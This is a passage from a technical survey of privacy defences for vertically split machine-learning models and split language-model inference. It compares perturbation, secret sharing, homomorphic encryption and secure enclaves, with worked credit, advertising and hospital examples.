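The measurement of σ has a more basic problem. It uses the length of the whole vector of standard deviations, but the formula needs the standard deviation of each number. If 64 numbers have equal noise, the length is eight times the correct value, so the calculated ε is one eighth of the correct value.

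They conclude that the encoder is effective against feature reconstruction, but their attack results do not settle the matter. On MNIST with half the features hidden, the attack's error was slightly lower with the encoder (2.15) than without it (2.32). Under the usual ways of scaling images, guessing the average pixel would give a lower error than either, so the attack had failed even without the encoder. The attack also used the scores, not the embeddings.

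### Training against a simulated attacker

The parties can also train the network to leave private information out of the embedding. In adversarial training, a decoder tries to recover the features while the rest of the system learns to predict well and make the decoder fail. In simplified form, the system minimises

prediction loss − λ × decoder error

A larger λ favours privacy over accuracy. A related method penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the features and the embedding, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

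Neither method needs to add much computation to each prediction, but both require the parties to plan the defence before training. Adversarial training also prepares the system for one particular decoder. A larger decoder, or one trained after the system is finished, may recover information that the first one did not.

### Comparing the defences

Many defences perturb the gradients that parties exchange during training, often to hide the bank's labels from the fintech company. The table separates those results from attacks on predictions. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

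| Test | When the attack happens | Attack | Defence | Cost to the model | Leakage without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Credit | Prediction | Decoder with similar records and queries | Noise on embeddings | 1.5 points of AUC | 98.2% and 98.1% of features |
| Yang and colleagues, Credit | Prediction | The same decoder | Noise on training gradients | 1.4 points of AUC | 98.2% and 96.8% of features |
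| Kang and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | Prediction | Search for a matching image | Training on blends of four images | 3.1 points of accuracy | Similarity of 0.34 and 0.07 |
| Kang and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | Prediction | Search for a matching image | Variational encoder | 0.07 points of accuracy | Similarity of 0.34 and 0.02 |
| Kang and colleagues, credit data | Training | Passive party infers labels from gradients | Gaussian noise on gradients | 0.8 points | 50.0 and 2.2 points of AUC above chance |

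Noise on gradients hid labels very well during training but barely protected features at prediction time. Two more elaborate training defences that Yang and colleagues tested also left more than 98% of the Credit features recoverable. A buyer should therefore ask whether a defence changes the embeddings the company sends for each new applicant.

Noise on gradients did not fully protect the bank's labels after training either. In Kang and colleagues' tests on credit data, a passive party could use its own trained part of the model to infer new applicants' labels. The noise reduced its advantage only from 21.8 to 19.6 points.

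*VFLAIR-LLM* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for language models split between a data owner and a model provider. It includes nine defences and three attacks that reconstruct the owner's text. The defences include adding noise, setting most of the embedding to zero, replacing words, adversarial training and penalising mutual information. The attacker knows all the model's weights but has no other data about the owner. The benchmark measures leakage as the share of the original text recovered, and combines this with the model's performance into one score.

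Its settings show how loosely researchers can use the term "differential privacy". The values of ε for the basic noise defence range from 50 to 500, and even 50 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. Such noise may still stop some attacks, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

### Split language models

In a split language model, the user's device runs the first few layers and a server runs most of the rest. The device sends the server hidden states, which are embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Unlike the bank, the server often knows the weights of both parts.

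*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) tested three attacks on such systems. In two of them, the attacker could make unlimited queries and had other text to learn from. Both recovered prompts with over 90% accuracy, even when that text was of a different kind from the target prompts. In the third, the attacker had limited queries and no other text, and accuracy was above 50% in most cases.

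Text is easier to recover exactly than numerical data such as bank balances. An attacker who gets close to a token's embedding can recover the exact token by picking the nearest one in the vocabulary. Categorical features, such as a person's occupation, have the same weakness. In Yang and colleagues' test with made-up records, the attacker recovered 88% of the categorical features in the Bank dataset but only 45% of the numerical ones.

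*What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes an attack called ActInv, in which the server searches for token embeddings that reproduce the hidden states it received. Trying every possible prompt would take far too long, so the server gradually adjusts the embeddings as continuous values. The paper relies on a proof that identical hidden states imply identical inputs, so under ideal conditions a perfect match would reveal the whole prompt.

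Running more layers on the device may help. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which inversion became much less successful as the network got deeper. But if different inputs always produce different hidden states, depth does not remove the information. Running more layers also gives the device more work.

Split-and-Denoise, one of the defences in Gu and colleagues' benchmark, adds noise to the embeddings before the device sends them. An attacker can prepare for noise by training on noisy examples. The benchmark includes an attack of this kind, BiSR, which learns to make a rough reconstruction from noisy data and then refines it by searching for a better match. Gu and colleagues report that BiSR has performed strongly on models including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2.

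Some systems shuffle the numbers in each hidden state into a secret order. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an earlier attack that gets around this by sorting. Suppose a token's hidden state is (0.7, −0.2, 0.4) and the device sends (0.4, 0.7, −0.2). Sorting either version gives (−0.2, 0.4, 0.7). The server can compute the hidden state for each possible token, sort it and compare it with the sorted values it received.

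It does this one token at a time, using the tokens it has already recovered. In models where each hidden state depends only on the text so far, recovering a 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 would take at most a million comparisons.

Mixing the numbers together as well as shuffling them blocks this simple comparison. *When Shuffling Fails* attacks one such system, KV-Cloak, which protects the stored values that a language model reuses while it generates text. The attacker supplies repeated text, so most of the shuffling only swaps identical values and few distinct arrangements remain. The differences between these arrangements reveal the secret transformation that the system reuses. A fintech company that disguised every embedding with the same secret transformation could face a similar risk if the bank knew or chose some of the inputs.

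### What a failed attack proves

Security proofs for encryption cover every attacker within stated limits, such as a limit on computing power. An experiment shows only that a defence resisted the attacks the researchers tried, with the knowledge they gave the attacker.

A small change to the attacker can make a system look safe. When Kang and colleagues gave the attacker a stand-in network with fully connected layers instead of convolutional ones, the similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.08 with no defence in place. They suggest that passive parties can prevent the attack by keeping their network's structure secret, but a decoder does not need to know that structure. In Yang and colleagues' tests, even a single-layer decoder recovered 97.7% of the Credit features.

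An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to privacy. In Yang and colleagues' tests of noise on the Bank dataset, a recovery rate of 18.96% appears six times, across different attacks and noise levels. This is below the 21% from random guessing, which suggests that those decoders failed to train properly, and a real attacker would notice this and try again.

The fintech company can run a more demanding test itself, because it has as many pairs of features and embeddings as it wants. It can train a decoder on the perturbed embeddings and the bank's features together, then compare the decoder's guesses with the best guesses from the bank's features alone. If the embeddings do not improve the guesses, the company has evidence that its defence resists that kind of decoder, though a better one might still succeed.

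## Why perturbation is often chosen, and how to choose or combine

Perturbation is often chosen largely because it is easy to implement. A company can round its scores or add noise to them with a few lines of code, whereas encryption and secret sharing change how the whole prediction runs. But some of the usual arguments for perturbation are weaker than they seem.

### Testing the reasons for perturbation

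The most common argument for perturbation is speed. Perturbing a score takes milliseconds, while Fenaux and colleagues cite measurements in which activation functions took up to 93% of the time for a prediction under MPC. In transformers, attention alone took up to 80%. These figures apply to deep networks, whereas a logistic model needs only one encrypted addition. Speed also matters less to a bank that scores its customers overnight, since it has hours to finish. The comparison also makes sense only when noise is added to intermediate values, because noise on the final score does not protect those values.

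Perturbation also spares the companies from creating, storing and replacing keys. When several companies share a key, every key holder must take part in decryption, so an outage at one company stops everyone from decrypting results. This matters less in the vertical setting, because every company already has to be online to supply its features. But careful perturbation requires someone to store each applicant's noise and count the requests. Hashing and variational encoders also require the companies to retrain the model.

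An encrypted system also gives the bank scores it can read, because someone decrypts them at the end, so the argument that perturbation keeps scores readable does not favour it over encryption. Under encryption, the bank may lose a readable model if the companies decide to hide the weights. Perturbation can make scores harder to use, because noise can push a probability above 1 and PRIVEE can rank a weaker applicant above a stronger one.

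The best argument for perturbation is that it changes the output. The bank can invert an exact score even if the companies encrypted the computation that produced it, and only making the score less informative prevents this.

### What cryptography offers in return

A cryptographic guarantee protects against specific parties. Jin and colleagues prove that if one of three servers is corrupted but still follows the protocol, it learns nothing beyond its own shares of the input and output. The proof assumes the attacker chose which server to corrupt before the protocol began. A buyer can check most of these conditions by asking who runs each server and whether any two have the same owner.

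The guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A single share of a secret number contains no information about that number, so no decoder can recover it from the share. A perturbed embedding may resist every decoder researchers have tried and still fail against a new one.

Accuracy is the other advantage. In the running example, two servers add shares of 8 and −3 to get exactly 5, and the bank gets the same score, 0.622, as it would without protection. CKKS adds a small error, and polynomial substitutes for activation functions can add a larger one, but the designers can measure both before launch. Perturbation deliberately adds noise to the score, which changes some decisions.

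### Where the methods compete and where they work together

For intermediate values, the companies mostly have to choose between computing on shares and adding noise. If servers compute on shares of the fintech company's embedding, nobody sees the embedding, and adding noise as well would reduce accuracy for little benefit. If computing on shares takes too many resources, the companies can add noise instead, which needs fewer resources but gives weaker protection.

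Someone has to be able to read the released score, so encryption must end there, but perturbation can limit what that reader learns. A system can therefore encrypt everything up to the score and then round it. The choice of defences depends on whether cryptography is practical for the companies' intermediate values and how much detail the bank needs in the score.

### Computing a less revealing answer

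MPC can produce that less detailed answer directly, so no coordinator sees the exact score. In the simplest case, the answer is yes or no. The servers hold shares of the total, compare it with the approval threshold and send the bank only the result.

Rounding takes a few more comparisons. A score rounds to 0.6 if it lies between 0.55 and 0.65, which means the total lies between 0.20 and 0.62. The servers can check whether the total exceeds each of the ten values that correspond to scores of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, then add up the "yes" answers while these are still in shares. For a total of 0.5, six answers are "yes", so the bank receives a 6 and reads it as 0.6. The servers don't have to compute the logistic function, and they can make all ten comparisons at once.

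A bank that can lend to only 100 people needs to rank its applicants, and separate yes-or-no answers cannot provide a ranking. The servers could find the 100 highest totals and return only those names. This takes many more comparisons, but the bank would learn neither the scores nor the order within the list.

The servers can also add noise before anyone sees the result. In Jin and colleagues' system, the servers jointly generate shares of Gaussian noise in advance, which is possible because the noise does not depend on anyone's data. No server knows the noise, so none can subtract it.

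Having the servers add noise once to the total can take much less noise than having every company add its own. Suppose ten companies send partial sums to a bank, and each wants noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to hide its contribution. If each adds its own, the total carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6. If the servers add the noise once, the standard deviation stays at 0.5. Even if nine companies gave the bank their sums, this noise would still hide the tenth company's sum, because neither the bank nor the nine companies would know the value of the noise.

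This advantage disappears with a single passive party and a linear model. The fintech company can add noise of 0.5 to its −0.3, and the total is as noisy as if the servers had added it. The advantage returns with a neural network, because the company would have to add noise to perhaps 100 numbers in an embedding, while the servers only need to add it to the score.

None of these outputs is safe against unlimited requests. A bank that submits false incomes can still use yes-or-no answers to narrow down someone's deposits.

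### Combining MPC or encryption with differential privacy

Jin and colleagues, at Visa Research, combined MPC with differential privacy to train a vertical model. Each company runs its own part of the model as usual and sends shares of its embeddings to three servers, which train the head. For each training record, the servers calculate how the head should change and limit the size of that change. They sum the changes for a batch and add noise to the total before updating the head. When training ends, the servers publish the head.

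They tested this on CIFAR-10 images split between two companies, with ε = 8. With the best settings, their protocols reached 73–75% accuracy after 100 passes through the data. When each company instead added noise to its own embeddings, accuracy was about 24%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The comparison shows the value of adding noise late, but the two systems protect different information. Noise on each embedding hides the individual record from whoever receives the embedding, while noise on the head hides whether a record was in the training data. An attack that tried to detect training records scored 0.68 without protection and at most 0.52 with it, where guessing would score 0.5.

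Like other differentially private training, this does not protect a new applicant. Publishing the head may even help an attacker, because the bank then knows one more part of the model that produced the score.

Yıldırım and colleagues combined homomorphic encryption with differential privacy in the horizontal setting. Their clients train an encrypted model. When the clients want to inspect or release it, the server adds noise to a separate encrypted copy, which the clients decrypt together. On handwritten characters, this gave a test loss of 1.09, compared with 2.37 when clients added noise in every round. The estimated ε was also lower, at 4.32 instead of 7.26. These estimates come from attacks on the trained models, so a stronger attack could raise them.

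One reason to add noise to the model rather than to its predictions is that noisy predictions use up some of the privacy budget with every answer. If each answer has ε = 0.1, the simplest accounting gives a total ε of 10 after 100 answers. A model with noise already added can answer any number of questions without revealing more about its training data.

That solution does not work for the applicant, whose features enter the computation again with every request. But if applicants' features are separate, an answer about one applicant does not use any of another's privacy budget. A coordinator therefore needs a budget for each applicant, and the system as a whole can keep answering requests.

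### Protecting only part of the embedding with MPC

Fenaux and colleagues combine the methods inside the head. Each client splits its embedding into a small private part, which goes through a head that runs under MPC, and a larger public part, which goes through an ordinary head without encryption. A final layer under MPC merges the two results.

To protect the public part, they trained the clients' models against a discriminator, a network that tries to identify which of three clients sent an embedding. By the end of training, it was right 31.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. They conclude that the public embeddings reveal no information about the source client's data.

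That conclusion goes too far. In their setting, a random split decides which client holds each of a customer's card transactions, so all three clients have statistically similar data. Even if a client sent its transaction amounts in plain form, the discriminator might be unable to tell who sent them. An attacker would want to know what the embeddings contain, so a better test would be to train a decoder to reconstruct the transactions from them.

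The hybrid was more accurate than running the whole head under MPC, at 76.7% compared with 74.2% on the fraud data, and it also made smaller errors when predicting shop sales. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that training against the discriminator made the model discard irrelevant detail. A company could use this design when a full MPC head is too slow, as long as it treats the public part as perturbed, not encrypted, data.

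### Trusted hardware

A secure enclave is a third way to protect intermediate values. The companies send encrypted features to the enclave, which decrypts them, runs the ordinary model and returns the result. The computer's owner cannot see or change what happens inside. The other companies can use remote attestation to check which program the enclave is running before they send it anything.

Enclaves avoid most of the overhead of computing on ciphertexts or shares. Huang and colleagues report that inference in an enclave is sometimes six to seven times slower than ordinary inference, so a model that normally takes 2 ms might take 14 ms. The program running in the enclave can also round the score, add noise or count requests before it releases an answer.

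In exchange, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Side channels, such as timing or memory use, sometimes let attackers infer what an enclave is doing. Huang and colleagues exclude these attacks from their analysis, as do many papers on the subject. An enclave also gives no output privacy unless someone programs it to restrict the answer.

### When a company tampers with its part

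All these defences stop people from learning too much. A company that supplies false values is a separate problem, and privacy defences can make the false values harder to notice.

Huang and colleagues designed an attack in which the passive party ruins the bank's predictions. This party first infers some of the bank's labels from what it saw during training and uses them to build a stand-in for the bank's part of the model. It then searches for small changes to its own data and model that produce wrong predictions while keeping its embeddings close to the unaltered ones. The same changes work for every applicant, so the attack does not slow the passive party's replies. Three existing detection methods caught only 29% of the tampered predictions on average.

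The VeFIA defence repeats a random sample of predictions using an enclave on the passive party's computer. The enclave checks that the data and model match fingerprints it stored earlier, then runs the first layers. The coordinator runs the remaining layers, and the bank compares the result with what the passive party sent. The passive party does not know which predictions the bank is checking.

The table shows the bank's accuracy when the passive party tampers with every prediction, and how much tampering VeFIA can detect without slowing the system down.

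| Dataset | Accuracy without tampering | Accuracy with tampering | Share of predictions checked | Tampering that VeFIA detects with 99.99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 75.0% | 54.2% | 34.4% | 0.10% of predictions |
| Credit card fraud | 98.0% | 48.6% | 39.6% | 0.01% |
| Medical images | 97.3% | 61.7% | 0.42% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.0% | 34.7% | 0.35% | 11.2% |

Huang and colleagues summarise the last column as an average of 5.4%, but the values vary widely. On the Bank dataset, the enclave is fast enough to check about a third of the predictions. If the passive party tampers with 22 out of 21,969, the chance that none is detected is roughly (1 − 0.344)²², or 0.01%. Image models run much more slowly in the enclave, so the bank can check fewer than one prediction in 200. A passive party that tampers with only a few images would probably go undetected.

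VeFIA also cannot verify that the data was true when the enclave took its fingerprint. This matters for a feature such as deposits, which may change every day, because each new balance needs a new fingerprint and a company could enter a false balance before the enclave records it.

Perturbation complicates these checks. If the fintech company adds random noise to its embeddings, they will not match the enclave's even when the company is honest. The enclave would have to generate the noise itself or be given the seed that produced it. Under MPC the bank never sees the embeddings, so the servers would have to do the comparison.

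### What teams chose in a public competition

A competition run by the British and American governments shows what teams choose when judges assess both privacy and accuracy. In its financial crime track, described in NIST's *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge*, teams looked for suspicious payments in synthetic data from Swift, the financial messaging service. A messaging network held the transactions and banks held the account information.

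DrivenData, which runs data science competitions, built the system that tested the American entries. Its director of engineering, Qi, reports in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* that all the top teams used differential privacy and that most added homomorphic encryption or MPC. The organisers had asked for both input and output privacy, so this does not show that the teams would have combined these methods if free to choose. Much of the differential privacy also protected training data, as in Jin and colleagues' system.

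The second-placed American team, PPMLHuskies, used encryption to extract features from the joint data and differential privacy to train the model. The third-placed team, ILLIDAN Lab, used encryption and noise when transferring features. The British prizewinner Featurespace relied more on perturbation. According to The Paypers' *Featurespace gets funding from the UK and US governments to prevent fraud*, it planned to use local differential privacy and k-anonymity, which makes each record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others.

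To make predictions, Visa Research's entry relies on the fact that the only extra information the banks hold is a flag marking each account as normal or abnormal. The messaging network calculates two scores for a transaction, one for each possible flag. It then runs a two-party protocol with the bank to select the correct score without revealing the flag to the network.

This method is fast because the model runs without encryption, but it shows the limits of input privacy. If a normal account would score 0.2 and an abnormal one 0.9, a network that receives 0.9 can tell that the account is flagged as abnormal. Releasing only an alert would not hide the flag, because the two scores fall on opposite sides of any sensible threshold. It would help if the scores were 0.6 and 0.9, since both would raise an alert.

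The competition also paid teams to attack the finished systems. The winning team, from ETH Zurich, focused on the banks' flags and reported general attacks with near-perfect accuracy. NIST does not identify the entries that these attacks broke, so the result is not evidence for one defence over another. Anthony Cardillo, who came second working alone, searched the source code for small errors in how teams had applied sound techniques. A proof covers only the protocol, so a buyer still needs someone to examine the software.

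These were prototypes on synthetic data, so they are weak evidence about what companies use in practice.

### A procedure for choosing

Someone choosing a defence can work through six steps:

1. **List the attackers.** For each party, write down what it sees, what it already knows and whom it might collude with. Include a coordinator bought by the bank, and a supplier that sends false data.
2. **Find the least detailed output that supports the decision.** Compare the number of classes with the number of hidden features. The companies can also measure under MPC how closely their features correlate, and drop any that the bank could almost predict from its own data. Those are the easiest to reconstruct and often add little to the model.
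3. **Set the time limit, then choose how to protect the intermediate values.** Measure the slowest connection between the companies. If cryptography fits within the limit, use it. If not, try a simpler model or an enclave before relying on noise.
4. **Limit requests about each person.** Count them across months and across changes in the bank's inputs, and decide whether to reuse stored answers or stored noise.
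5. **Attack the complete system.** Assume that the attacker knows the defence and has all the information from the first step. Compare its guesses with the best guesses it could make without the output, one feature at a time.
6. **Keep monitoring.** Audit a random sample of predictions, look for repeated requests with altered inputs, and repeat the attack test whenever the model changes.

If the attack test shows too much leakage, the companies should re-examine the output before they buy stronger encryption. The three cases below are hypothetical.

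### Overnight credit scoring

The bank wants to rescore 10,000 customers by morning, using the fintech company's data on their deposits. The likely attacker is the bank itself, which receives the scores and may know the model. Five risk bands would give the bank enough detail to set credit limits, which it needs to do, but a yes or no would not.

The two companies can secret-share their partial sums and compare each total with the four boundaries between the bands. For a logistic model, this should easily finish overnight. Neither company has to trust an outside server with its data, though they need a safe source of Beaver triples.

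The bands still reveal something about a customer's deposits. For the applicant with $30,000 on deposit, the bank's own contribution is 0.4 and the weight on deposits is 2. The exact score of 0.731 falls in the band from 0.6 to 0.8, so the bank can infer that the deposits are below about $49,300. A month later the customer's income rises, and the bank's contribution becomes 0.8. The score moves into the top band, so the deposits must be above about $29,300. If the deposits have not changed, the bank has used two ordinary requests to narrow the width of the possible range from $100,000 to $20,000.

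Storing the first answer would not solve this, because the bank has a good reason to ask again. The companies could instead generate noise for each customer once, keep it in shares and add it to every later total. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the bank's estimate would typically remain off by about $25,000, however many monthly totals it collected. The bank could still notice large changes in the deposits, because the noise would stay the same.

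Fixed noise also means that a customer wrongly refused once would be refused again every month until their circumstances changed. With an approval threshold of 0, this would happen to about 2% of customers with a true total of 1.0. The bank would need a way for them to appeal, perhaps with a manual check of their deposits.

### Real-time advertising

Jin and colleagues give the example of an advertising platform that knows people's browsing history and a shopping platform that knows what they buy. Suppose the advertising platform asks for the predictions and has 50 ms to choose an advertisement. Even the smallest MPC head that Fenaux and colleagues tested took 450 ms for a batch on a fast local network, so running a neural network on secret shares is too slow.

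Perturbation is a reasonable choice here, and the shopping platform can do most of the computation in advance. Each night it could reduce each customer's purchases to a four-bit code, which places the customer in one of at most 16 groups. The advertising platform would store the codes and make its predictions without contacting any other party. Repeated requests would reveal nothing new because they would use the same stored code. If fresh noise were added for each request instead, it would average out quickly for someone who sees dozens of advertisements a day.

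The shopping platform should use the same code for every campaign. If it made a separate four-bit code for each of five campaigns, the five codes together could divide customers into about a million groups, enough to single many of them out. It should also remove sensitive purchases, such as medicines, before it calculates the codes. To check whether the code still reveals those purchases, it can test whether a model predicts them better from the code and browsing history together than from browsing history alone.

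If the codes make the choice of advertisement too inaccurate, the platforms could try an enclave. A small model might still finish within 50 ms inside the enclave, which could return only the chosen advertisement.

### A rare-disease prediction between hospitals

One hospital has a patient's symptoms and scans, and another has the same patient's genetic results. They want to know whether the patient is likely to have a rare disease.

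Accuracy matters more than speed because noise that changes a diagnosis could harm the patient, while the doctor can wait a minute. MPC or homomorphic encryption is therefore the natural choice for the intermediate values. With only a few requests a week, the overhead of each one hardly matters.

Output privacy is much harder to achieve. If the disease almost never occurs without a particular genetic variant, a doctor who sees a high score can infer that the patient has the variant. Noise strong enough to prevent that inference would also hide the diagnosis. The hospitals can return a recommendation to test further instead of a score, but the doctor would still have reason to suspect the variant. The hospitals have to decide who may receive the answer and obtain the patient's consent to that disclosure.

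The request is sensitive too, because it reveals to the second hospital that a doctor suspects the disease. The first hospital could send 20 patients' identifiers, each with a secret-shared marker that is 1 for the real patient and 0 for the others. The servers would multiply each result by its marker and add the products, so that only the real patient's result came back. The second hospital would see all 20 identifiers but not know which patient the request was about. This takes about 20 times as much computation, and the other 19 patients have to be plausible candidates.

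Differential privacy for the training data would make training updates much noisier in this case. In Jin and colleagues' method, the servers divide the noise by the number of records in a batch, so at the same noise setting, each update from a batch of 16 patients would carry eight times as much noise as one from a batch of 128. Hospitals with only a few dozen cases may do better to keep the model in shares, never publish it, and limit who can query it.
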